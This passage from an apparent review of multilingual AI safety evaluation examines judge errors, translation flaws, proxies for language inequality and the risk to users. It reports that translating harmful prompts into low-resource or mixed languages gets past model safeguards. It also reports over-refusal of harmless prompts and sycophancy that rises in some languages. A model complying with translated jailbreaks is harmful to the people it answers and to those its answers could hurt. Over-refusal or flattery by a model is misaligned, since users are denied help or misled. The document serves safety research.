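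Judges seem to make both kinds of error. According to Sabadin and colleagues, RTP-LX found that models used as judges in 28 languages had difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. This makes some answers look safer than they are. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusals in ten African languages. An existing evaluator found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of these languages, but more in English. The paper's own evaluator found more refusals in the African languages than the existing one did, perhaps partly because it could read longer texts without cutting them off. Some of the apparent gap may therefore have come from refusals that the first evaluator missed.

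Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's judgments against those of two human evaluators on 30 responses per language. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese. It was 1.00 in Swahili, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for that language, so translation errors could have misled them without lowering kappa. With 30 responses, one or two disagreements can also change kappa greatly.

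The choice of judge matters even when agreement is good. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the measured rate for GPT-4o mini across all ten languages rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A stricter judge changes the gap only if it is stricter in some languages than in others. This is probably the case, because three LLM judges agreed with each other less in Javanese (a kappa of 0.66) than in English (0.78). Judges can also be weak in languages that aren't low-resource. In the governments' second joint exercise, the judge and the annotators disagreed most in Japanese.

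Some researchers translate the answers into English before judging them, as Welo Data does for its leaderboard. The judge then works in its best language, but translation can turn a garbled answer into fluent English or remove the harmful detail from a clear one.

### Mistranslated prompts

Mistranslation can make a harmful prompt milder. If the judge sees only the translation, it counts a helpful answer as safe, which shrinks the measured gap. If the judge compares the answer with the English original, as in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation*, it may count the same answer as compliance with a harmful request, which widens the gap.

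MultiJail contains translation errors even though native speakers translated it. Zhang and colleagues asked speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 translations, and the raters judged 40 (4.2%) to be poor or unintelligible. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car had become a question about warming one up, and a question about selling drugs to children had "medicine" in place of "drugs". The Chinese version of a question about drugging someone's drink asked how to drink it secretly.

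These softened prompts made models look less safe. The configurations responded safely to the Bengali question about warming a car only 43% of the time, much less often than expected from the difficulty of the English version. The judge may have flagged harmless answers, or the models may have guessed what the question was supposed to mean. Either way, the result is poor evidence of how the models respond to a clear request in Bengali.

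Mistranslation has a modest effect on a language's overall rate if few prompts are faulty. If 4.2% of prompts are badly translated, the rate can change by at most 4.2 points. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. When Gaikwad kept only prompts that two translation systems rendered similarly, each language's rate changed by at most 2.4 points. But even a two-point change would matter for leading models, because their measured gap on MultiJail is below one point.

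Machine translation into less common languages can be much worse. Migone found that models broadly agreed on which language families were riskiest, but this ranking was confounded with degenerate translations, in which the text breaks down, so the study can't establish that those languages are riskier in themselves. The differences between models are better supported because they remained after every control Migone applied. According to Welo Data's account of the earlier version, all ten models received identical prompts, so a bad translation would have reached every model.

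### Garbled and useless answers

How a study counts garbled answers can make the gap several times larger or smaller. Suppose a model gives five harmful answers and 95 refusals to 100 prompts in English. In Bengali, it gives ten harmful answers, 60 refusals and 30 answers that make no sense.

| Treatment of the 30 garbled answers | English rate | Bengali rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
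| Leave them out | 5% | 14.3% | 9.3 points |
| Count them as unsafe | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

Counting garbled answers as unsafe produces a large safety gap that mostly reflects the model's poor Bengali. This often happens when researchers measure refusals and treat every other answer as a failure. If they count garbled answers as safe instead, the results hide the model's poor Bengali.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. People labelled the answers for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. Most models refused less often in the two African languages, and more attacks on them succeeded. But when a model understood little, it seemed safe largely because it failed to engage with the prompt. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' answers more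 than their safety rules did.

Reporting two numbers solves much of the problem. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues separated the share of answers that are relevant from the share of relevant answers that are harmful. In the Bengali example, these shares are 70% and 14.3%. The first would show that the model is bad at Bengali, and the second that it is also somewhat less safe in that language.

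### What a careful study reports

A reader can work out most of these effects if the researchers publish enough detail. At a minimum, they should report:

- the unsafe-response rate in every language, including English, with the number of prompts and a margin of error
- how they chose the prompts and languages, especially if they used earlier results to find large gaps
- the share of irrelevant or incoherent answers, separately from refusals and harmful answers
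- how often native speakers found that the judge had missed harmful answers or flagged safe ones, in each language
- the share of prompts that native speakers judged faulty, and the result without those prompts
- how much the answers changed when they ran the same prompts again
- the rate of over-refusal on harmless prompts

Whether a study measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, can change its conclusion. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer harmful prompts in most languages than in English. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused harmful prompts at a fairly stable rate, but its over-refusal rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages. Testing only harmful prompts would have shown little difference between languages for Qwen.

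The harmless prompts need checking too. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts who spoke the languages review their prompts, and the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some of what the study counts as over-refusal may therefore have been reasonable caution. MultiJail has the reverse problem. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 supposedly harmful prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one asking how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

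## Which proxies track the inequality best?

No proxy tracks all three gaps well. Most languages have never been used in a safety test, so researchers need proxies, which are quantities that are easier to measure and stand in for the missing results. Counts of papers and datasets measure how much attention a language gets, but they don't predict well how a model behaves in it. The most promising proxy for behavior is the model's own score on general-ability tests in the language, followed by the number of tokens it needs per sentence and the amount of web text in the language. The evidence for this order is thin because it comes from only a few dozen languages and mostly from small or old models.

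### Number of speakers

The number of speakers measures how many people a failure could affect, not how likely the failure is. The figures usually come from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and they depend heavily on whether the count includes second-language speakers.

Portuguese has about as many native speakers as Bengali but about forty times as much text online. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions in 23 languages, classes Portuguese as high-resource because it accounts for 4.2% of web content and has over a million Wikipedia entries. Bengali's share of Common Crawl is around 0.1%.

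The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, plots the number of speakers against the number of web addresses for many languages. English has nearly half of all addresses. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

Speaker numbers also predict research attention less well than the speakers' approximate GDP does, although the two are closely related. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, modelled the number of language-technology papers on each language and found that GDP gave a substantially smaller prediction error. They also found that papers covering more languages didn't get more citations, so researchers have little career incentive to add a language.

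### Web text and Wikipedia

Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages in each language. Few developers disclose which languages are in their training data, so researchers use this share to estimate how much pretraining text a model had in each language. Some use the number of Wikipedia articles instead, but this is a poor guide where bots write the articles. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a Philippine language, is one of the largest by article count, and bots wrote most of it.

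Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested Common Crawl share in 31 languages as a predictor of a model's internal state rather than its unsafe-response rate. They recorded the activity inside Qwen3-32B while it answered questions as an ordinary assistant and while it played characters such as a soldier or a shaman. The difference between the two averages is a direction that separates the assistant from the characters. They then compared each language's direction with the English one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

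The similarity ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish, and its correlation with Common Crawl share was 0.77. In two other models, the correlation was 0.83 (Gemma 2 27B) and 0.48 (Llama 3.3 70B). Common Crawl share can therefore track the similarity much better in some models than in others.

Chinese was the main exception. Its share of Common Crawl is among the largest of the 31 languages, but its similarity to English was only 0.62. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the model was probably trained on even more Chinese text than the web share suggests. If only quantity mattered, that should have raised the similarity. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a different persona in Chinese, partly because it avoids politically sensitive topics in that language. Measures of text quantity cannot detect this kind of difference.

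Cut-offs are also a problem, because a language close to the 0.1% line can change category without any change in how models behave. Yoo and colleagues list Bengali as medium-resource among their 31 languages but as low-resource among the nine they took from MultiJail.

The evidence on unsafe answers themselves is weaker. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, ranks four languages by loss of safety and reports that the order is consistent with their digital footprints. Yoruba has the largest footprint, Igbo and Hausa have moderate ones, and Igala has almost none. Since Igbo and Hausa could come in either order, a random ranking would match one time in twelve.

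In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave Bengali, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic as examples of the least safe languages on XSafety, and said these were generally the languages with the least pretraining data. Japanese is an exception, because it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, which puts it in the high-resource group by the usual cut-off.

### Early evidence on pretraining coverage

Much of the case for using the amount of web text in a language as a proxy for how unsafe a model is in that language comes from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024). They machine-translated harmful English prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and gave them to GPT-4. Among the answers relevant to the prompt, 0–2% were harmful in each high-resource language, compared with 25–38% in each low-resource one.

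The two groups don't overlap, but within the low-resource group the amount of text made little visible difference. The rate was 27% in Urdu, which has tens of millions of native speakers, and 28% in Kamba, a Kenyan language with far fewer speakers. Only 65% of GPT-4's answers to the Kamba prompts were relevant, so 18% of all its answers to them were harmful.

To find the cause, Shen and colleagues trained the small model Llama 2 7B on safety examples translated into several languages. The table shows the average share of relevant answers that were harmful.

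| Version of the model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| After safety training | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| With extra multilingual pretraining, then the same safety training | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 points |

The gap was small until safety training, which worked much better in the high-resource languages. Every language had the same amount of safety data, so Shen and colleagues concluded that the problem probably lay in pretraining, where the model had seen too little of the low-resource languages to benefit from safety training. Their conclusion fits a further result from a second model, which they trained to pick the better of two responses. It was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than chance.

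But the only direct test of the explanation, in the last row of the table, doesn't support it. Extra multilingual pretraining lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both groups and didn't change the gap between them. The extra text may have been too little to matter. Another possible cause of the gap is that the machine-translated safety examples were worse in languages such as Kamba than in French.

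Lemofouet and colleagues nevertheless cite the study by Shen and colleagues as suggesting that safety failures are "highly related" to uneven pretraining coverage. That may be right, but Shen and colleagues reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations. Later results also complicate it. Qin and colleagues made a newer model much safer in Bengali with safety training that included Bengali examples, though perhaps the model had seen enough Bengali in pretraining for the examples to work.

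### Resource class

Resource classes combine the amount of web text in a language with its number of labelled datasets, so they share the weaknesses of both measures. Their advantage is that they already cover more than 2,000 languages.

Shah and colleagues sorted 38 languages into three resource tiers and measured how much of the variation in sycophancy between languages the tiers explained (R²). The tiers explained 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, 33% for Aya Expanse, 48% for Gemma 3, 61% for Qwen 2.5, 67% for Mistral and 72% for Sarvam-M. This is some of the best evidence that a language-level proxy predicts a safety-related behaviour, though the behaviour is agreeing with the user and the models are small.

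The tiers fit Sarvam-M best, but nearly all of the variation they explain is a jump in sycophancy in the five languages of the lowest tier (Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia). Outside that tier, the model was no more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A high R² therefore doesn't mean that behaviour worsens steadily from one tier to the next. Someone who used the tiers to predict Sarvam-M's behaviour in Tamil would have overestimated its sycophancy.

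### Counts of papers and datasets

Counts of papers and datasets measure the research gap and the coverage gap directly. They are proxies only when someone uses them to infer how safely models behave or how good the data is.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined whether the quality of safety data follows resource level in French (high-resource), Swahili (mid-resource) and Hausa (low-resource). Quality followed resource level cleanly for only two of six kinds of gap. French and Swahili each had originally written material for four of six categories of harm, and Hausa had it for two. Swahili had such material on misinformation, while French had none. Annotators agreed least in Swahili.

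The audit also found that several Swahili datasets were new annotations of the same few collections of text, so counting datasets would count that text more than once. Translation inflates counts in a similar way. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the multilingual training data of the guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data.

In one hate-speech detection task, the least-resourced language had the highest score. HASOC, a series of competitions in detecting hateful and offensive posts, included a task in 2023 on Bengali, Assamese and Bodo, a language of north-east India. According to *Cross-Linguistic Offensive Language Detection* (2023), a paper by one of the competing teams, there had been little research on Assamese or Bodo. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) gives the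 best macro F1 scores as 0.73 for Assamese, 0.77 for Bengali and 0.85 for Bodo. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 for hateful comments and the F1 for the rest.

Ranking the three languages by resources would have put Bodo last. But the scores come from different sets of comments, and the Bodo comments may have been easier to classify. The competitors also had labelled comments to train on in each language, which low-resource languages normally lack. The result suggests that a language can have a good filter soon after somebody labels data for it, but it is not evidence that a chatbot would refuse a dangerous request in Bodo.

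### Tokens per sentence

Measuring how many tokens a model needs for a sentence takes only the tokenizer and a small sample of text, so researchers can do it even for languages with no benchmarks. The count also differs between models, unlike the number of speakers or the share of web pages.

The differences are large. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Petrov and colleagues that token costs vary between 2- and 15-fold across languages. Because tokens per word is unreliable for languages written without a space between every word, Yoo and colleagues used tokens per character instead. That has its own problem, because one Chinese character carries much more meaning than one letter. Comparing translations of the same sentence avoids both problems:

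token ratio = tokens in the other language / tokens in English

A sentence that takes 20 tokens in English and 90 in Burmese has a token ratio of 4.5. The ratio depends partly on the translator, since a wordier Burmese translation raises it.

In Yoo and colleagues' study, tokens per character tracked the similarity to English more closely than web share did, with a correlation of −0.88. In a regression with both predictors, each kept some predictive value, with standardised coefficients of 0.49 for web share and −0.43 for tokens. After they accounted for web share, tokens did not help predict how strongly the model separates the assistant from the characters.

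The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Shah and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with tokens per word in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but this relationship did not hold in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M.

*The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on general ability, not safety, across five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 regressions, but the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. The paper cautions that languages with little training data also tend to need more tokens, so the token count may partly reflect the amount of data.

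But a high token count doesn't always mean that a language lacked data. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes how researchers first took Nepali's high count as a sign of missing data and added Nepali text to the tokenizer's training data, but this didn't lower the count. More text could not have helped, because the rule that divides text into words before the tokenizer learns anything did not treat Nepali vowel signs as letters.

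Pattnayak and Chowdhuri considered a different explanation for the safety differences, that tokenizers lack some of the characters in South Asian scripts. They ran 5,000 translated prompts through two multilingual tokenizers and found no unknown characters in any of their 12 languages, so they ruled out script coverage as the cause. However, the tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the chatbots they tested, and a tokenizer can recognise every character in a word and still break it into many pieces.

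### General ability and translation quality

A model that answers ordinary questions well in a language has probably learned enough of it to recognise a dangerous request. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages and found a rank correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its unsafe-response rate on ordinary harmful requests. This correlation pools all six models, so it may partly reflect more capable models being safer in every language.

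The main obstacle is that general-ability tests cover almost as few languages as safety tests do. Global-MMLU, a translated exam on many academic subjects, covers 42 languages, only 0.6% of the world's total. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) could use Global-MMLU for only four of its six low-resource languages, because the exam lacks Burmese and Khmer.

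The relationship may also change at the bottom of the scale. A model with a moderate grasp of a language can understand a request for a bomb recipe and fail to refuse it, while a model with almost no grasp may produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer. Unsafe answers could therefore be most common in languages that a model knows fairly well, and a straight line fitted to the tested languages would then overestimate the danger in the rest.

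Translation quality can mean how well machines translate a language in general or how well someone translated a benchmark's prompts. The first is another measure of ability and has the same limits. The second affects how accurate a safety score is, but it isn't a property of the language. Zhang and colleagues found only weak correlations, at most 0.21 on MultiJail, between the quality of a prompt's translation and how safely models answered it. They compared prompts within the same language, so their result doesn't show whether models are less safe overall in languages that machines translate poorly.

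### Language family and script

Language family and script are known for almost every language, so they are convenient proxies when no other information is available. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), automated attacks succeeded in 41% of conversations in English, 49% in other languages that use the Latin alphabet, and 68% in languages that use another alphabet.

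That is a large difference, but languages with other scripts also tend to have less web text and higher token counts. Ivanova's results on the Qwen2.5 model suggest that script alone is a poor proxy. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, yet the model failed to refuse far more often in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian. Language family doesn't explain this either, because Tajik and Belarusian are both Indo-European and Bashkir is Turkic.

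Shah and colleagues report that resource tier alone explained 32% to 72% of the variation, depending on the model, and that adding language family and script raised this to 61% to 91%. Much of this increase could be an artefact. Their 38 languages span 10 families and 18 scripts, and several scripts, such as Khmer and Odia, are used by only one language in the sample. A regression can fit such a language perfectly by adjusting the coefficient for its script.

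Giving every family and script its own term in the regression adds 23 terms, after removing duplicates, to the three for the tiers. Adding 23 terms of random numbers instead would raise the share explained by 19 to 44 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The family and script terms raised it by 18 to 31 points, so this analysis gives no good reason to think that family and script matter, although they may.

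Similarity to English is a related possible proxy, which Yoo and colleagues measured by comparing lists of basic words. Languages with more English-like vocabularies had assistant directions closer to the English one, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after accounting for web share. Migone's 79-language study can't settle whether language family is a good proxy either, because faulty translations affected its ranking of families.

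### Different rankings for different models

Speaker count, amount of web text, resource class, language family and script each give a language a single value. Each therefore ranks languages in the same order for every model, even though models differ in which languages they handle worst.

Neuwinger and colleagues report unsafe-response rates on translated prompts for each language they tested. The table shows the rates of two open models for the first nine languages in alphabetical order.

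| Language | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 25.8% | 4.0% |
| Amharic | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Arabic | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Armenian | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Basque | 18.2% | 5.7% |
| Belarusian | 19.2% | 2.9% |
| Bengali | 25.1% | 14.0% |
| Bosnian | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Bulgarian | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Amharic is the safest of the nine languages for Olmo and the second least safe for Llama. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.23, so the order for one model does not help predict the order for the other. Nine languages are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but no fixed ranking could fit both columns well. Most of these proxies also rank English as safest, but it was not the safest in many of the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested.

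Token counts and general-ability scores at least vary with the model, but they would not capture the effect of safety training, which can differ between two models that are equally capable in a language.

All the correlations come from languages that somebody was able to test. The languages that most need a proxy have less text than any of these, and nobody knows whether the same relationships hold for them.

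### Weighting languages by speakers

Some questions concern the whole world's languages, not any one of them, such as how much of the world the existing benchmarks cover. The answer depends on whether each language or each speaker counts equally. Blasi and colleagues propose a measure that allows both, and anything in between:

M = Σ d(L) × u(L), where d(L) = n(L)^α / Σ n(K)^α

Here u(L) is the utility of a technology in language L, defined as its performance divided by the best possible performance, and n(L) is the number of speakers. The weight d(L) is the language's share of total demand, and the denominator sums over all languages K. The exponent α, which Blasi and colleagues write as τ, sets how much the number of speakers affects a language's weight. Setting α to 0 weights all languages equally, and setting it to 1 weights all speakers equally. M ranges from 0, if nobody benefits, to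 1, if the technology is perfect in every language.

To apply this to benchmark coverage, let u be 1 if any safety dataset includes a language and 0 if none does. The datasets that Röttger and colleagues audited cover 31 languages, excluding the 106-language set of trolley problems. With α at 0 and about 7,000 languages in the world, M is 31/7,000, or 0.4%. Including the trolley problems would raise it only to about 1.5%.

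With α at 1, the result depends on which languages the 31 are. Suppose they are the 25 languages in Joshi and colleagues' top two resource classes, which have 4.1 billion speakers, and six average-sized languages from the next class down, which have about 0.24 billion. All the classes together have 7.5 billion speakers, so M is 4.34/7.5, or 58%.

| α | What counts equally | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
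| 0 | Each language | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | Neither | Roughly 14% |
| 1 | Each speaker | 58% |

The middle figure is rougher than the others because it uses the class average for each language's number of speakers and leaves out the 4,500 or so languages that Joshi and colleagues didn't classify.

Anyone who quotes one of these figures is therefore also choosing a value for α, and that choice affects which languages take priority. If Bengali had no safety dataset, adding one would raise coverage by about 3 percentage points with α at 1, but by only 0.014 points with α at 0. A dataset for a language with 300 speakers would also add 0.014 points with α at 0, but practically nothing with α at 1. Blasi and colleagues ranked languages by how much the world would gain from better technology in each. Weighting by speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, a balanced weighting favoured languages such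 as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and a weighting closer to equality between languages favoured small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

Coverage can be partial. A researcher could set u at 0.5 for a language whose only benchmarks are translations, or base u on a model's safe-response rate in each language. That rate can be divided by 100%, the best possible rate. Blasi and colleagues divide by the score in the best language when the best possible performance is unknown, but doing so here would give a perfect 1 to a model that answered half of all harmful requests unsafely in every language.

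The measure also treats all speakers of a language alike. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya, a difference that a single score for Swahili would hide.

### What a Gini coefficient adds

M is an average, so it can't distinguish a technology that works fairly well for everyone from one that works perfectly for most people and badly for the rest. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, measures how unevenly something is spread. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies it alongside Blasi and colleagues' measure to Indian languages, and *GlobalBench* (2023) does so worldwide. For n languages with scores x and an average score x̄, it is:

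G = Σ |x(i) − x(j)| / (2n²x̄)

The sum is over every ordered pair of languages. G is 0 when all languages have the same score and approaches 1 when only one language among many has a nonzero score.

Suppose Model A gives safe responses to 90% of harmful requests in each of five languages with equally many speakers. Model B gives safe responses to 100% in four of them and 50% in the fifth. M is 0.9 for both. The Gini coefficient is 0 for Model A and 0.09 for Model B, but 0.09 sounds trivial for a model that gives unsafe responses to half of the harmful requests in one language.

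Calculating the Gini coefficient from unsafe responses gives a very different impression of the same behaviour. Model B's unsafe response rates are 0% in four languages and 50% in the fifth, so its Gini coefficient is 0.80, the highest possible value for five languages. A Gini coefficient for safety therefore means little unless the researchers state which rate they used, and they should report the average rate and the worst language's rate alongside it.

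The Gini coefficient is not very informative about coverage because so few languages have any. If 31 of 7,000 languages were covered equally and the rest not at all, the coefficient would be 0.996, and doubling the number of covered languages would lower it only to 0.991. It is more useful within a limited group, such as the 31 languages that already have datasets, where it could measure how far English dominates. It also does not show which languages are worst served, and a developer could lower it by making a model worse in English.

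### Matching proxies to questions

The best proxy depends on the question. Counting papers is the right way to find neglected languages, but a developer who used the count to decide where a model is dangerous could easily test the wrong ones. A better approach is to rank the untested languages with two or three proxies, run a small test in some of the languages where the proxies disagree, and keep the proxy that best predicted that model's results.

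| Question | Most suitable proxy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many people could a failure affect? | Number of speakers | Many speakers may not use the model, or may use it in another language |
| How much do researchers study the language? | Number of papers, or speakers' GDP if there is no count | Poor guide to how models behave |
| Can researchers test models in it now? | Number of datasets, with native and translated ones counted separately | Reused text inflates the count |
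| How much of it did a model see in pretraining? | Share of Common Crawl | The developer may have used a different mixture |
| Where should a developer look first for unsafe answers? | The model's general ability in the language, or its token ratio if there is no test | Misses the effect of safety training, and may fail for the least-resourced languages |
| Will a filter for harmful text work in it? | None; it takes a test on labelled examples | Resource level would have ranked Bodo last |
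| How much of the world do benchmarks cover? | Blasi and colleagues' measure, with α at both 0 and 1 | The two answers can differ more than a hundredfold |
| How evenly is safety spread across tested languages? | Gini coefficient, with the average and the worst language | Depends on whether it uses safe or unsafe responses |

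## What does the inequality mean for risk once a model is in use?

Unequal safety work across languages creates two risks. The first is that people who use a model in a neglected language may get dangerous answers, or no help at all. Researchers have documented these failures, but no study seems to have measured how often they hurt anyone. The second is that anyone who can translate may use a model's weakest language to get help that it would refuse in English. The two risks may call for attention to very different languages.

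### Harm to users and misuse by outsiders

A rough estimate of the yearly harm to people who use a model in a given language is:

harm to users = n × e × p × s

Here n is the number of people who use the model in that language, and e is the number of risky situations each of them brings to it in a year, such as asking what to do after an overdose. The share of those situations in which the model answers unsafely is p, and s is how bad an unsafe answer is on average. Safety benchmarks estimate only p, and only to the extent that their prompts resemble what people really ask.

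A criminal needs only a translation program and one language in which the model complies, so the risk of misuse depends on the highest p in any language, however many people speak it. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages. According to Sabadin and colleagues, translation raised the rate at which the prompts got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Lemofouet and colleagues identify the model as GPT-4 and put the rate for high-resource languages below 15%.

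All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe one model in three languages, with severity measured in arbitrary units.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (n) | 200 million | 20 million | 500,000 |
| Risky situations per user per year (e) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unsafe answers (p) | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| Severity (s) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total harm to users | 1,000,000 | 640,000 | 160,000 |
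| Rank for harm to users | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank for misuse | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Halving the unsafe-response rate in Language A would prevent 500,000 units of harm to users but would not reduce misuse, because an attacker would use Language C. Halving it in Language C would prevent only 80,000 units but cut the attacker's success rate from 40% to 20%.

Total harm also doesn't show how unequal the risk is for individuals. The average user of Language C suffers 64 times as much harm as the average user of Language A. Choosing whether to set priorities by total harm or individual risk is the same as choosing whether to weight languages by number of speakers or equally.

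A model's safeguards may be weakest when a prompt mixes languages. Mustafa and Wu report that the mixed-language prompts in CSRT raised attack success by 46.7% compared with attacks in English alone. Many people in India, Nigeria and Singapore mix languages in ordinary conversation, so the same weakness could affect users who aren't trying to attack the model.

### Languages in use and languages tested

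More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The company has published little about the languages they use, but its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The mix of languages is different in two public logs of conversations. The figures for WildChat come from *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), and those for the other log come from *ShareChat* (2025).

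| Source | What it counts | English | Next languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, April 2023 to May 2024 | Conversations | 53% | Chinese 13%, Russian 12% |
| ShareChat, published in 2025 | Conversations | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0%, all others under 3% |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Active ChatGPT users | Under half | Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic |

OpenAI's figures are the best guide to ChatGPT itself. WildChat recorded conversations with a free chatbot that needed no account, which may have attracted people in China and Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share. But even in Australia, a mainly English-speaking country, only 60.7% of the 37,845 conversations in WildChat were in English, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

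Spanish and Portuguese, the most used languages on ChatGPT after English, are missing from Anthropic's main tests of harmful requests and from the governments' last two joint exercises. Public benchmarks exist for both languages, and OpenAI may test in them privately, so this is mostly a gap in what companies and governments publish. Japanese is the second most common language in ShareChat but isn't in the top ten in the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, where Italian is third.

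The mismatch is worse where use is growing fastest. Among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Mustafa and Wu found Central Asian languages largely absent from safety evaluation. Burmese, Lao and Khmer were among the languages in which small models were most likely to agree with the user. The share of people using AI rose by 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). These increases start from low levels, and the figures for Laos and Cambodia don't show which language people used.

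Nobody outside the companies can work out n for most languages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page, breaks use down by country, age and topic but not by language.

### People who switch to English

The number of speakers in a country is a poor substitute for n, because many people use chatbots in English even when it isn't their first language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, sampling up to 250 regular users per country. It compared the languages in the conversations with the languages people speak in each country. English was strongly over-represented in Asia and Africa, and the languages that models handled badly were particularly under-represented.

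When users switch to English, fewer people are exposed to a model's failures in a language such as Hausa. But those who keep using Hausa probably include many who know little English, and they are the least able to check an answer against an English one. Switching may not fully protect the other users either. The OECD's incident monitor entry *AI Chatbots Provide Lower-Quality Responses to Iranian Users* (2026) describes research in which chatbots gave less accurate and sometimes offensive answers to people with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States.

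Others don't use the models at all. In countries where a low-resource language dominates, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of this difference comes from income, internet access and similar factors. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* estimates that the 9.9% would have been about 12% without the language barrier. That estimate is uncertain because two of the paper's four statistical methods don't rule out zero effect. The paper also classifies each country by one dominant language, which puts the Democratic Republic of Congo among the high-resource countries.

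The number of users could rise quickly as more people get online. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) found that in 15 countries with low internet access, 23% of people online used AI, slightly more than the 20% average in other countries. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used AI, but 34% of those with internet access did. Wider internet access would therefore increase harm to users even if the models' unsafe-response rates stayed the same.

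People in richer and poorer countries also use chatbots for different things. In the Copilot data, schoolwork was more common as a main use in poorer countries, while personal care, which includes health and mental health, was more common in richer ones (a correlation of 0.52 with income). If this pattern also holds for occasional questions, people in poorer countries ask chatbots fewer health questions. Each bad answer could still do more harm there, because a doctor may be harder to reach.

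### Documented failures

The clearest case of physically dangerous advice is in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger. In 2025, Inuwa-Dutse showed that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Lemofouet and colleagues, who describe the study, report that the model also produced content that could amplify hate speech.

A benchmark translated from English would probably miss the product advice. Refusal training may not help either, because the user's request can be harmless. The model needs information that the product is poisonous. Inuwa-Dutse's examples come from deliberate testing and don't show that anyone followed such advice.

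In the second case, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four chatbots in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about the war and about Jews, repeating each question ten times in English and ten in Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published that July, concludes that every model was less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

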